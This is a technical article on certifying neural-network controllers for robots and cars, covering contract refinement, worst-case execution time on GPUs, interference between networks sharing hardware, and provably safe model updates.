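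The worst failure came from a controller that the researchers wrote themselves to satisfy the mission-only requirement literally. It came too close to the worker in all 30 standard episodes and made contact in 29. This shows how bad a component can be while meeting that requirement, but not how often a language model would produce one like it.

The ordinary-language brief contained the same facts as the derived one, and the model's choice under it was also safe, so the results don't show that a formal requirement works better than careful prose. The quotient's practical advantage is that a program can recompute it when a neighbour changes. In a comparison of 288 simpler governors, the number of safe ones fell from 24 to 12 when the researchers allowed perception reports to be up to 0.80 s old. The exact quotient identified all 12 and no others. The mission-only requirement still accepted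 120, and the stricter version for the controller accepted none, which would have left the supplier without a workable design.

### Whose fault, and how sure

A saturated contract excuses a component for a whole episode if its assumption fails at any time, even after the component has already failed. Damera and colleagues therefore judge each episode step by step, and count a failure against a component only if its assumption had held up to that moment. When the robot comes too close to the worker, they look for the first condition that failed: the worker's permitted movement, the accuracy of perception, the drive's tracking or the controller's safety distance. If a neighbour failed because the controller had already broken the neighbour's assumption, the controller is at fault. In the six violations, the worker and all the neighbours had kept to their contracts, so the controller was at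 fault.

The researchers apply a standard bound to the clean episodes. If each episode fails with probability ε, then N independent episodes are all clean with probability (1 − ε)^N. So after N clean episodes, the probability of a violation in an episode is at most 1 − β^(1/N), with confidence 1 − β. For 30 episodes and 95% confidence, this is 0.095. The unsafe choice also completed 30 clean episodes, so it gets the same bound. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean episodes, all drawn from the conditions the robot will meet in use.

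In a separate experiment, the language model did write working code for the perception component. That code met the system requirement in 30 live episodes, but only after an earlier live run had exposed a dropped lidar scan, a scenario that the tests did not include and that the quotient can't supply unless someone declares it.

These results come from simulation, with one language model and very few deliveries. The model chose or wrote an ordinary control program, which engineers can read and whose running time they can analyse, so the study doesn't test a learned policy that computes each command itself. It doesn't test hard deadlines either. The contracts limit the age of the reports the controller receives, but not the time it may take to compute a command. If the controller's slot braked more than 200 times in an episode because of missed control deadlines, the researchers blamed an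 overloaded computer and replaced the episode with a new run.

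## What fixed and known behaviour means, and which learned policies have it

Engineers can't read a neural network as they could read the warehouse robot's governors, so if they want to certify one, they have to state what their argument takes for granted about it. For the braking system, the argument has five premises:

| | Premise | It would be false if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model of the controller allows everything the real controller can do. | the model has a limit of 50 ms, but the network sometimes needs 62 ms |
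| 2 | The model refines the quotient. | the model allows 60 ms after an unmarked detection |
| 3 | The other components and the surroundings meet their specifications. | a worn detector needs 35 ms |
| 4 | Components affect each other only through their declared actions. | the controller slows down the brake unit's software on a shared processor |
| 5 | The deployed controller is the one the engineers modelled. | a garage installs a retrained network |

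Let X be the real controller, M the engineers' model of it, S the specification of the detector and the brake unit, and T the requirement on the whole car. Premises 1 and 2 give X ≤ M ≤ T\S, and Theorem 10 of Goorden and colleagues then gives S ∥ X ≤ T. By premise 3, the real detector and brake unit, S′, refine S. Composition preserves refinement, so S′ ∥ X ≤ S ∥ X ≤ T. Premise 4 ensures that S′ ∥ X describes everything that passes between the parts of the car, and premise 5 ensures that X is the controller on board.

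The five premises together imply that the car brakes in time, so any dispute must be about a premise. Premise 2 is about how two descriptions relate, and a program such as Ecdar can compare them. The other premises are about physical devices. Premise 4 depends mostly on the hardware and premise 3 partly on the road, but premises 1 and 5 depend on what kind of policy the controller is and exactly what is fixed about it.

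### Three meanings of "fixed"

A controller has fixed output times if its state determines when the next output comes. This property is the output urgency that the Aalborg theory requires of an implementation. A controller has a fixed function if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. It has fixed parameters if the numbers inside the network don't change after deployment, which makes it a frozen policy.

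A controller can have any one of these properties without the others. A frozen network that adds a random delay of up to 5 ms to every answer computes a fixed function, but its output times vary. A controller that chooses "soft" or "hard" at random and always answers after exactly 30 ms has fixed output times but no fixed function.

The Aalborg theory doesn't require a fixed function, but it does seem to require fixed output times, which no real network has.

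### Why jitter does not break the argument

A network may take 31.2 ms on an image and 31.9 ms on the same image a minute later, because other data now occupies the processor's fast memory. Engineers call this variation jitter. A controller that might either answer or keep waiting once 31.2 ms have passed violates output urgency, so it is not an implementation. Nobody could write down a controller state that includes the contents of the memory, so it doesn't help much to argue that this state determines the time. The difficulty looks serious because Theorem 10 applies only to implementations.

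A range of times is enough if it is sound, meaning that it contains every response time that can occur. Suppose M allows 10 to 50 ms and this range is sound, but the car once brakes too late even though the detector and the brake unit met their specifications. The lateness is visible after a finite time, by which point the controller has taken only finitely many steps. For example, it may have answered one detection after 31 ms and the next after 44 ms.

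Let P be another controller that follows this record exactly, waiting 31 ms the first time and 44 ms the second. If an input differs from the record, P switches to answering as early as M allows. P's state includes its history, so the state determines every output time and P is an implementation. P also stays within M, so P ≤ M ≤ T\S. By Theorem 10, a car with P always brakes in time. But P, the detector and the brake unit can together produce the record in which the car braked too late. This is a contradiction, so the late braking can't have happened.

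Every finite run of the jittering controller is therefore a run of some implementation within the range. The implementation may differ from run to run, but the theorem covers all implementations in the range.

The argument has to satisfy the theorems' conditions:

- M must be locally consistent, so that P always has a permitted way to continue. The 10-to-50 ms model is, because it can wait forever in idle and can always send a command by 50 ms in its deciding location. The proof of Theorem 3 already constructs an implementation for any single step that such a specification allows, and P repeats this construction along a whole run.
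- P must have the same inputs and outputs as the quotient, which the loops that ignore "obstacle" and "brake" ensure.
- The failure must be visible after a finite time. A missed deadline is, but a violation of "the car brakes again eventually" is not.
- M must be deterministic. The real controller need not be, because the argument uses only the record of what it did.

Engineers can also avoid Theorem 10 by checking S ∥ M ≤ T directly, with the full range in M. Theorem 8, on composition, holds for all specifications, not only implementations, so the jittering controller can appear in the proof as a specification X with X ≤ M, as long as X is deterministic.

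The Oxford theory does not have this problem. Chilton and colleagues let specifications and implementations be combined freely, and their quotient puts no condition on when the missing component produces outputs.

A range discards information. If a network needs up to 58 ms, but only after detections marked "early", a model with a single range of 10 to 58 ms would fail, while a model with separate ranges for early and late detections would pass.

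Real clocks run slightly fast or slow, which introduces a separate error. *A Parametric Counterexample Refinement Approach for Robust Timed Specifications* (Traonouez, 2012) extends the Aalborg theory with a way to calculate the largest timing error a specification can tolerate. The method solves the specification's game with some allowance for error. If the component loses, the method extracts the opponent's winning strategy, calculates which allowances that strategy rules out, and repeats the process. For a simple chain, arithmetic is enough. With the 10-to-50 ms controller, the car brakes within 95 ms. If each of the three components could be late by Δ, the condition is 95 + 3Δ ≤ 100, so the car can tolerate about 1.7 ms per component.

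### Six kinds of policy

For premise 1, it is therefore useful to ask whether a policy has a sound upper time limit and where such a limit could come from. The table assumes that each detection starts one calculation.

| Policy | Output times | Function | Parameters | Possible source of an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen feedforward network | fixed apart from jitter | fixed apart from rounding | fixed | one pass through the network |
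| Recurrent network | fixed apart from jitter | fixed only for the whole history of inputs | fixed | one step |
| Policy that samples its actions | fixed apart from jitter, unless it can choose to wait | not fixed | fixed | one pass, if waiting is not an option |
| Network that stops early on easy inputs | vary with the input | fixed apart from rounding | fixed | a pass through all the layers |
| Model that writes its output token by token | vary with the length of the output | fixed only without sampling | fixed | a cap on the number of tokens |
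| Policy that keeps learning | fixed apart from jitter, if only the parameters change | changes over time | not fixed | one pass, if only the parameters change |

A feedforward network sends its input once through a sequence of layers. In the standard design, it performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so its running time varies only because of the hardware. The same input also gives almost the same output every time. Small differences can arise because parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, which can change the last digits of the result. This rarely matters, but it can change the command when two options are nearly tied.

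A recurrent network also keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step, so the same detection can lead to different commands depending on what came before. The theory allows this because a state may contain the memory. Goorden and colleagues point out that their theory remains sound even for systems that no timed automaton can represent, although they don't know how to manipulate those systems automatically. Engineers therefore only need a simpler M that allows everything the network does, rather than an automaton that reproduces it. For timing, M can leave out the memory if every step performs the same operations.

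Sampling means that the policy calculates a probability for each possible action and then draws one at random. If every action is a command, the draw affects only which command the car gets. But if one of the actions is to wait, the draw can also delay the command. Suppose a policy runs every 10 ms after a detection and each time chooses "command" with probability 0.9 and "wait" with probability 0.1. The chance that it has sent nothing after five choices is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This chance shrinks with more choices but never reaches zero, so the delay has no sound upper limit.

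Greedy selection, which always takes the most probable action, removes the randomness. In this example, the policy would send the command at its first choice. But for some unusual image, even a greedy network could give waiting the highest probability every time it chooses. The engineers therefore have to prove that it never waits too long, or add ordinary code that sends a default command when time is nearly up.

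Some networks save time by stopping after a few layers if an intermediate result already looks certain. Such a network might answer after 12 ms on an empty road and after 48 ms in heavy rain. The function stays fixed, and the time depends largely on the state, including the image. Stopping early doesn't help with a hard deadline, because the upper limit has to cover an image that needs every layer.

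Some models write their output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 does in its reasoning step. Capping the number of tokens limits how long such a model can run. If each token took 4 ms, for example, a 55 ms limit would allow 13 tokens. The designers must then decide what the controller sends if the model reaches the cap mid-sentence, because an incomplete answer may contain no command.

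A policy that keeps learning is the only one of the six without fixed parameters, but its response time may be among the easiest to bound. If learning changes only the parameters of an ordinary feedforward network, every version performs the same number of operations, so a time limit for one version holds for the next. The time can still depend on the parameters in some cases, such as on hardware that skips multiplications by zero. Training can also undermine premise 4 if it runs on the controller's own processor. Learning can completely change the content of the commands, including whether they meet a requirement such as keeping the requested deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s².

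### When the manufacturer retrains the controller

Most manufacturers would probably freeze a controller before delivery and replace it from time to time with a retrained version. Each replacement makes premise 5 false until somebody renews the argument. Because of Theorem 8, the engineers don't have to redo the proof about the whole car, but the supplier has to redo the local proof that the new network meets the old specification C.

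How much work this takes depends on what C contains. If retraining leaves the architecture unchanged, the timing analysis usually remains valid, but someone still has to check that the new program differs from the old one only in its parameter values. A proof about the commands has to be redone, because retraining can change every parameter and even a small change can alter the command for some image.

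Premise 5 can also fail without retraining. Engineers often convert a finished network to less precise numbers to make it faster, or compile it for a different processor, so they should model the final program on the final hardware. A digital fingerprint of the parameter file would let a garage confirm that it is installing the version that passed.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (October 2026) argue for organising certification around such local proofs. They consider vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose networks, which their makers may update after delivery. They think certifying a single version before deployment suits such systems badly. They propose a "continuous assurance case" that would link every safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. When a component changes,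 engineers would renew only the evidence that depends on it.

In their scheme, an update that keeps to the component's interface contract needs work only on that component, while a change to the interface may invalidate claims about several others. In the braking system, retraining the controller with the same inputs and outputs would be a local update. Adding "early" and "late" marks to the detections would change the interface, so both the detector and the controller would need new specifications and the proof about the car would have to be redone.

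Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda, with no supporting theorem or experiment, and list better theories of "modular re-assurance" among the things still missing. For timing, Theorem 8 already supplies part of what they ask for, but not the local evidence, which for a large network is often statistical. A finding that the new version meets C in 99.9% of cases does not establish refinement, so Theorem 8 does not apply. Zheng and colleagues recognise this difference and warn against merging proofs, test statistics and field observations into a single confidence score.

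Engineers can sometimes shorten the local proof by comparing the two networks. Suppose they have proved that the old network's request is always between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s², and then prove that the new network's request never differs from it by more than 0.4. The new request is then always between 6.1 and 7.9, which is within the limits of 6 and 8. This helps only when retraining has changed little. Engineers can also prove a property in advance for a whole region of parameter settings. To check a new version, they then only need to compare each parameter with the region's bounds. This can also work for a controller that never stops learning.

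### Controllers that keep learning

If a controller learns while driving, there is no time to redo a proof after each update. The theory can still describe the controller as a single component whose state includes its current parameters. For this component to refine C, every parameter setting that learning can reach must produce behaviour that C allows, whatever data the car collects.

Checking each setting is impossible, so the update rule has to preserve refinement. This means that a controller that meets C before an update must also meet C afterwards, whatever the data. Every later version then meets C if the first one does.

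The timing of an update also matters. Suppose the controller installs new parameters 40 ms after a detection and restarts the calculation. The new version may take its full 50 ms, so the command can come 90 ms after the detection and the car can brake as late as 135 ms after the obstacle appears, even though both versions meet C when each runs on its own. In terms of refinement, the new version starts in its idle state while C is already 40 ms into its deciding location, and these states don't form a valid pair. The controller should therefore install updates only when idle, and it must still answer on time if a detection arrives during the installation.

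An update rule that changes a network's parameters but not its architecture preserves refinement with respect to timing, provided that the network's running time doesn't depend on its parameters and its outputs can't include a decision to wait. To preserve refinement for anything that depends on the network's outputs, the rule has to restrict which parameter values are allowed.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for updating a network while keeping a proven guarantee. It looks for a region around the current parameters in which every setting provably meets a requirement. An update can then come from any training method, and if it would take the parameters outside the region, they are moved to a nearby point inside. The guarantee does not depend on the new data or on the training method. If the network learns several tasks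 in turn, each task gets its own region, and later updates must stay where all the regions overlap.

A region that contains only the current setting would satisfy the definition but prevent all learning, so the method searches for a large one. Because finding the largest region of any shape is impractical, it searches only among simple shapes, such as boxes that give each parameter its own permitted interval. An earlier method, InterContiNet, starts with a large and possibly unsafe box and shrinks it until it meets an accuracy threshold. It looks for any valid box rather than the largest, which leaves the network less freedom to learn.

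In tests on image recognition, hate speech classification and adaptation to new languages, the new method matched or outperformed the usual ways of preventing a network from forgetting. But its guarantee only limits an average over the earlier task's data, which in the experiments means a minimum accuracy. Limiting the average error to 0.1% would still permit one late command in a thousand, which a hard deadline doesn't allow. Requiring an average of exactly zero wouldn't help, because researchers have to estimate the average from a finite sample, so there is still some probability that the guarantee is wrong.

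*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) obtains a guarantee for every case by restricting the method to problems with finitely many states and actions. Engineers first label an action unsafe in a given state if it could lead to an accident in the next step. A state is critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The aim is for the policy's most probable action to be safe in every critical state, before and after every update.

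The most probable action can change abruptly, which makes it awkward to optimise, so Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a state has k safe actions and their total probability is more than k/(k + 1), the most probable action must be safe. With three safe actions, the total must be more than 75%. The threshold comes from the case where the most probable action is unsafe and has probability p. Each safe action then has a probability of at most p, so their total is at most kp. Their total is also at most 1 − p, and both limits can hold only if it is no more than k/(k + 1).

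The next step is to find a box of parameter settings in which this holds for every critical state. A program passes intervals instead of single numbers through the network, which gives limits on the outputs for all settings in the box. These limits become looser with every layer, so deeper networks tend to get smaller boxes. After each training step, the update rule moves any parameter outside its interval back to the nearest endpoint. If a parameter may vary from 0.75 to 0.85 and training proposes 0.91, it becomes 0.85. Anisimov and colleagues prove that the policy then chooses a safe action in every critical state of the original task after every update.

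They tested the rule in small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and the new task has the holes in different places. The results are averages over ten training runs on a 4-by-4 grid:

| Update rule | Old task: critical states with a safe choice | Old task: episodes without a fall | New task: reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
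| Penalty for changing important parameters | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The certified box did not reduce the reward on the new task here, except slightly on an 8-by-8 grid. In the other grid world, where the agent must avoid poisoned apples, the two uncertified rules made an unsafe choice in 7% of the critical states on average. Counting accidents would have missed this, because the agents never reached the states where they would have chosen wrongly, and so every test episode was safe.

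This certificate is close to what premise 5 needs. It covers only the original task, so it doesn't protect against the new holes in the ice. This matters less for a braking controller whose specification stays the same while it learns. The certificate also assumes greedy selection, which excludes policies that sample their actions. The box may also contain no good policy for the new task. In that case, engineers could calculate a new box around the current parameters, which still meet the condition, and let learning continue from there.

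The rule certifies which action the policy chooses, not when, but a deadline can be written as a restriction on actions. Suppose the policy chooses between "command" and "wait" every 10 ms, and its state records how many steps have passed since the detection. The engineers could label "wait" as unsafe once the 50 ms limit leaves no time for another choice. A certified box would then preserve this deadline through every update, provided the time for each calculation is limited separately. However, the method needs a list of critical states. A grid world has few enough to write down, but even an image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰. The method in its present form might therefore suit a controller that receives a few signals from a separate detector, but not one that works directly from a camera.

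For larger networks, the manufacturer can let a copy learn in the background while the car drives with the frozen original. Engineers then prove that the copy meets C, and the car installs it the next time the controller is idle. The controller adapts more slowly because each improvement must be proved first, but premise 5 holds at every moment and engineers don't need any guarantee about the update rule.

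## Bounding the response time of a neural network on real hardware

A frozen network computes the same function in every car, but its running time also depends on the chip, the software that runs the network and whatever else the chip is doing. The braking system's controller must always respond within 55 ms of a detection. Jitter below that limit does not affect the proof, so engineers look for the worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware, over all inputs and hardware states.

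### From machine code to a time limit

No method can find such a bound for every program, because it would also settle whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues (2008), in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, explain that real-time programmers avoid this difficulty by limiting how often each loop can repeat. A static analysis can then derive a bound without running the program:

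1. It splits the machine code into blocks and works out in which orders the blocks can run and how often each loop can repeat.
2. It calculates the longest time each block can take on the given processor.
3. It finds the slowest possible route. If block i runs xᵢ times and takes at most tᵢ each time, the bound is the largest value of x₁t₁ + x₂t₂ + … that the branches and loop limits allow.

The second step is hard on modern processors. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache and fetches everything else from the much slower main memory. The time for a single instruction can therefore vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what ran before it. Suppose a loop runs 100 times, taking 0.2 ms in the first round, while it loads its data, and 0.1 ms in each later round, for a total of 10.1 ms. An analysis that ignored the cache and counted 0.2 ms for every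 round would give 20 ms, which is safe but almost twice the actual time. Analysis tools therefore track which data is guaranteed to be in the cache at each point in the program.

On some processors, a timing analysis tool can't safely assume the slower case when the cache contents are uncertain, because a slow step can make the whole program faster. Wilhelm and colleagues describe this effect, called a timing anomaly, on Motorola's ColdFire 5307. When the next instruction is already in the cache, this processor has time to predict which way the program will branch and to start loading instructions. A wrong prediction overwrites useful parts of the cache, and reloading them takes longer than the original cache miss would have. On such a processor, the tool has to analyze both the hit and the miss, and the number of cases can grow very large.

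At the time of the survey, most of industry used the simpler method of timing many runs and taking the longest. This measured maximum is usually below the true worst case, because nobody knows which input and cache contents to test. Companies can add a safety margin, but the measurements don't show how large it has to be. Publications about neural networks don't always distinguish the measured maximum from the true worst case. For example, *DARIS* (2025), which presents a scheduler for neural networks, uses the term "history-based WCET" for an earlier method based on ten-minute simulations.

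### Why a feedforward network suits the analysis

Ordinary control software has many branches. A program that tracks pedestrians, for example, might compare each new sighting with every pedestrian already recorded, so its running time depends on how crowded the street is. To bound that time, someone has to find the maximum number of pedestrians and the slowest combination of branches.

The control flow of a feedforward network barely depends on its input. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs needs 500,000 multiplications, whether the camera shows an empty road or a crowd. The layer sizes determine the loop bounds, and the program reads the same parameters from the same addresses in the same order every time. This makes the first step of the timing analysis nearly trivial and the cache contents easier to predict. The timing of a network with millions of uninterpretable parameters may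 therefore be easier to analyze than that of a few hundred lines of readable code.

The response time can still vary with the input, because some hardware skips multiplications by zero and some processors take longer to calculate with numbers extremely close to zero. Engineers can usually turn such features off or assume the slowest case.

A network's running time depends on more than the number of multiplications. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, ran ten image classifiers on an embedded device and compared their running times with their numbers of multiply-and-add operations. The count was a limited guide to running time, partly because it leaves out other operations between the network's arrays of numbers. A timing analysis has to include these operations as well.

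### Designs that lose the advantage

Several popular designs bring back input-dependent branches and loops, and the WCET has to cover the slowest path through each.

In a network that can stop early on easy images, the slowest path includes every layer and every test that decides whether to stop. Its worst-case time can therefore be longer than it would be without early exits. If 12 layers take 4 ms each and three tests take 1 ms each, the bound rises from 48 to 51 ms, even though the average time falls.

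Other policies use iterative sampling, which starts from random numbers and improves them over several passes until they form a usable movement. If the number of passes is fixed, the response time is bounded. For example, ten passes of at most 4 ms each take at most 40 ms, plus the time to process the image. But a version that continues until the result stops changing has no bound unless the designers limit the number of passes. They then have to decide what happens if the result is still poor at the limit.

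Bounding the response time of token-by-token generation requires limits on both the number of tokens and the time each one takes. The time per token tends to grow with the amount of text the model has to process, so multiplying the number of tokens by an average time isn't safe. If the last of 13 tokens can take 4.3 ms instead of 4, a simple safe bound is 13 × 4.3 = 55.9 ms, which is too long for the braking controller.

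### Memory allocation in inference libraries

Even when a network performs a fixed sequence of calculations, the software running it can make its response time vary. Developers usually load the trained network into an inference library instead of writing the multiplications themselves, and these libraries are designed mainly for a short average response time.

In *ANIRA*, Ackva and Schulz (2025) examined three common libraries, LibTorch, ONNX Runtime and TensorFlow Lite, for use in live audio effects, where a late result causes an audible gap. They monitored 50 consecutive runs of a convolutional, a recurrent and a mixed network, and recorded every operation whose duration can be unpredictable. One such operation is requesting memory from the operating system, which may take longer if memory is fragmented or another program is also requesting it.

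All three libraries performed such operations, in the first run and in later ones. LibTorch performed the most. It also used locks, which make one part of a program wait for another, and it opened files during the first run of the convolutional network. The first runs were often slower. With LibTorch and the convolutional network, the first nine were significantly slower than average. An earlier study had found the libraries safe after the first run, but it used simpler networks and a different detection method.

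The networks in this experiment were tiny, with at most about 30,000 parameters, and recurrent networks ran on only two of the libraries. The experiment doesn't show how much delay these operations would cause in a large robot policy. Even so, their presence alone is a problem for a WCET analysis, because the bound would also have to cover the operating system's memory management.

Ackva and Schulz solve the audio problem by running the network in separate threads, so that the part of the program that delivers sound never waits for memory. This doesn't bound the network's own running time, so their library estimates the longest run from benchmarks and delays the sound accordingly. A braking controller would need something stronger, such as code that reserves all its memory at startup.

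### Graphics processors and the 55 ms limit

Large networks usually run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of calculations in parallel and is hard to analyse. Wilhelm and colleagues complained in 2008 that processor vendors didn't disclose enough to build and check a timing model, and GPU makers publish little about how their chips share time between competing programs. Without this information, the second step of the analysis can't begin.

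Researchers therefore measure running times. *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (2025) summarises an earlier study of iPhone chips, in which running times on one chip roughly followed a bell curve. Such a curve helps predict how often a phone will be slow, but it never reaches zero, so it gives no maximum running time.

The table includes the driving model Alpamayo to show how far a current policy can be from the braking controller's limit. The other figures come from tests of image classifiers on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, reported in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026).

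| Network | Conditions | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, driving model | road tests | 99 ms |
| Alpamayo 1, driving model | after FlashDrive's speed improvements | 155.4 ms |
| ConvNeXt Large, large classifier | whole GPU | about 30 ms |
| ConvNeXt Large, large classifier | half of the GPU | about 56 ms |
| MobileNetV2, small classifier | whole GPU | about 7 ms |
| MobileNetV2, small classifier | half of the GPU | about 13 ms |

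Alpamayo is too slow for this controller, but it is designed to plan a path several seconds ahead, not to trigger an emergency brake. The classifiers aren't robot policies, but a network that only has to choose how hard to brake could be of similar size. The small classifier would finish well within the limit. The large one meets the limit when it runs alone on the GPU, but exceeds it by about 1 ms on half the GPU.

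None of these times is a WCET. Martín and colleagues raised each classifier's rate until a run overran its time slot, then looked for the highest rate at which three batches of 1,000 runs had no overrun. They call the result the "maximum guaranteed inference latency", but it is a measured maximum. If the runs were independent, 3,000 runs without an overrun would establish with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is late. At one detection per second, a command could still be late every 17 minutes, far more often than any regulator would accept for emergency brakes.

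### When two networks share a chip

Measurements of a network running alone also do not establish premise 4 of the certification argument, which says that components affect each other only through their declared actions. Suppose the detector and the controller run on the same chip. Their makers determined the detector's range of 20 to 30 ms and the controller's range of 10 to 50 ms with the other network switched off. In the car, both networks fetch their parameters from the same main memory, so the detector sometimes takes 38 ms. The car can then brake as late as 38 + 50 + 15 = 103 ms after the obstacle appears.

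The composition theorem doesn't cover this car, because the real detector no longer refines its specification, though it did when its maker tested it.

Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, measured such delays by running MobileNetV2 on the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano Super and, separately, on its general-purpose processor (CPU), while other programs kept the device busy. Each condition had ten trials of 500 runs. The "combined" load kept the CPU 75% busy, filled half the memory, wrote to disk and maintained four Bluetooth connections.

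| Load | CPU: average | CPU: slowest 1% took more than | GPU: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms | 10.6 ms |
| CPU 25% busy | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms | about 10.6 ms |
| CPU 75% busy | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms | about 10.6 ms |
| combined | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms | 10.6 ms |

At 25% load, the CPU version's average is well below 55 ms, but one run in 100 takes more than twice the limit. Load didn't change the network's outputs on the CPU, so the network would have passed an accuracy test under all of these conditions.

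The CPU and GPU versions also used different inference software and number precision, as Swami acknowledges, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware. The slowdown within the CPU version is easier to interpret because only the load changed. Part of that slowdown comes from competition for processor time rather than memory, and an operating system that gave the network priority might remove that part.

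Two networks running on a GPU can also delay each other through the power supply, even if each has its own part of the GPU. Martín and colleagues ran two copies of the same classifier at once, one at the highest rate it had sustained alone and the other at a gradually increasing rate, and counted how often the first overran its time slot. On the Orin Nano, the two networks together drew close to 20 watts, the most this computer supports, and the GPU's clock repeatedly dropped to about half its normal speed.

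Swami saw no such effect with up to four other programs running on the GPU of a very similar computer, probably because Swami's small network ran only ten times a second and left the GPU idle most of the time. Conditions in a car that runs several large networks continuously would be closer to those in the other experiment.

One way to make a neural network's answer more reliable is to let several different networks vote. According to Martín and colleagues, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety proposes this technique. But if the networks share one GPU to save money, the timing of the answer becomes less reliable.

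### Keeping the networks apart

The most direct solution is to put each critical network on its own chip, with its own memory and power supply. This restores premise 4 almost completely but requires more money, space and energy. *DARIS* notes that running one network at a time on a shared GPU also makes timing more predictable, but fewer networks can then run in the same time.

A GPU can also be divided between programs. Martín and colleagues tested a feature of NVIDIA's A100, a large data-centre GPU, that gives each program its own processing units and its own share of memory. Overruns stayed close to zero for a medium-sized classifier whatever the neighbouring program did, but a few appeared with larger networks once the neighbour ran fast enough. The small Jetson computers have a weaker feature that divides the processing units but not the memory. It did not isolate the networks on the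 Orin Nano, but it worked almost as well as the A100's on a larger Jetson with enough power. Even a few overruns are a problem for a hard deadline, and the experiments did not establish what caused those that remained.

Another approach is to design the chip around the timing analysis. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, November 2025) presents a processor with up to 16 worker cores. Each worker has a private memory that the other workers can't reach. A separate management core copies data between these memories and the main memory, following a timetable computed before the program runs. The workers can't delay each other, and the design avoids timing anomalies, so an analysis can bound each core's timing separately and combine the results. Only the main memory's access time still varies, so the timetable has to allow for the slowest access.

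The timetable works only if the flow of data doesn't depend on the input. An ordinary feedforward network meets this condition, but a network that skips some calculations for easy images would need extra assumptions.

Kirschner and colleagues built versions of the processor on a reprogrammable chip and had each multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices 100 times. The running times varied very little, but each matrix multiplication took about 4.33 seconds on the eight-worker version they recommend. At that rate, the processor could do about 14 million individual multiplications in 55 ms, while even small image classifiers typically need hundreds of millions. A purpose-built chip would be faster. The researchers have not yet run a whole network on the design or published a WCET for one, so their results are evidence that predictable hardware is possible but don't show that it is fast enough.

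Engineers can also leave the networks on the same hardware and widen their response-time ranges instead. If the detector's range covers its response time under the worst interference that any neighbour could cause, the detector again refines its specification and the composition theorem applies. For an ordinary GPU, nobody outside the manufacturer knows enough to calculate that worst-case response time. Measurements under heavy load, like Swami's, give only a lower limit on it.

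### Interfaces that state what a component needs

A range that allows for the worst possible neighbour is needlessly wide if the actual neighbour needs little. It would be better for each interface to also specify what its component takes from the hardware. Thiele, Wandeler and Stoimenov (2006) developed such interfaces in *Real-Time Interfaces for Composing Real-Time Systems*. A component receives some amount of a resource, uses part of it and passes on the rest, and it works only if it receives enough.

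Their running example is a shared data connection, and the same calculation works for memory. Suppose a chip's memory delivers 60 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the detector needs 20 and the controller needs 30. The detector passes on the remaining 40, the controller passes on 10, and both work. Now the supplier delivers a retrained controller whose larger network needs 45 GB/s. Tested alone, it answers within 50 ms and refines the old specification C. But in the car only 40 GB/s are left for it, so the resource interface rejects it.

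Thiele and colleagues prove that a system with these interfaces can still work after a component is replaced, provided the new component works whenever the old one did, passes on at least as much of the resource and places no greater demand on the components after it. The interfaces can also be used to calculate how much of a resource must be supplied to meet the components' needs. For the original detector and controller, the memory has to deliver at least 50 GB/s. This calculation is similar to the quotient, which computes the requirement on a missing component.

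A rate per second can hide short bursts, so for processors the theory uses curves instead of single numbers. For every length of time t, one curve, β(t), gives the least processor time available in any period of that length. Another, αᵢ(t), gives the largest number of times task i can start. If each run of task i takes at most eᵢ and has to finish within dᵢ, and the processor always works on the task with the earliest deadline, every task finishes on time exactly when

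β(t) ≥ e₁α₁(t − d₁) + e₂α₂(t − d₂) + … for every t > 0.

Suppose the controller needs 30 ms of processor time within 55 ms, and a program that updates the map needs 20 ms within 50 ms. Each starts at most once every 100 ms, and nothing else uses the processor. Together they can need 50 ms in a 55 ms period, which fits, and longer periods leave more room. If a new version of the map program needs 28 ms, the total is 58 ms, and one of the two can miss its deadline, although each would be on time alone.

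Resource interfaces still require a WCET for each task, because each eᵢ is a worst-case time that must include any slowdown the tasks cause each other through memory. The test above also assumes a known scheduling rule, so it doesn't apply to a GPU with an undocumented scheduler. And the interfaces have no states, so they can't replace a timed automaton that distinguishes an idle controller from one that is deciding. Engineers would have to check a new controller twice, once for refinement and once for resource use.

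For soft deadlines, an optimistic estimate may be enough. *DARIS* predicts each network's running time from the longest of its recent runs, which makes better use of the GPU, but the prediction will sometimes be wrong. A system with hard deadlines that uses such predictions, including those from a learned scheduler, needs a reliable fallback for when the network is late.

### Tolerating small timing errors

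Even a well-isolated controller doesn't send its command at the exact time specified in its model, because its clock is inexact and its output takes a moment to leave the chip. *Robust synthesis for real-time systems* (Larsen, Legay and colleagues, 2014) defines what it means for an implementation in the Aalborg theory to tolerate such errors.

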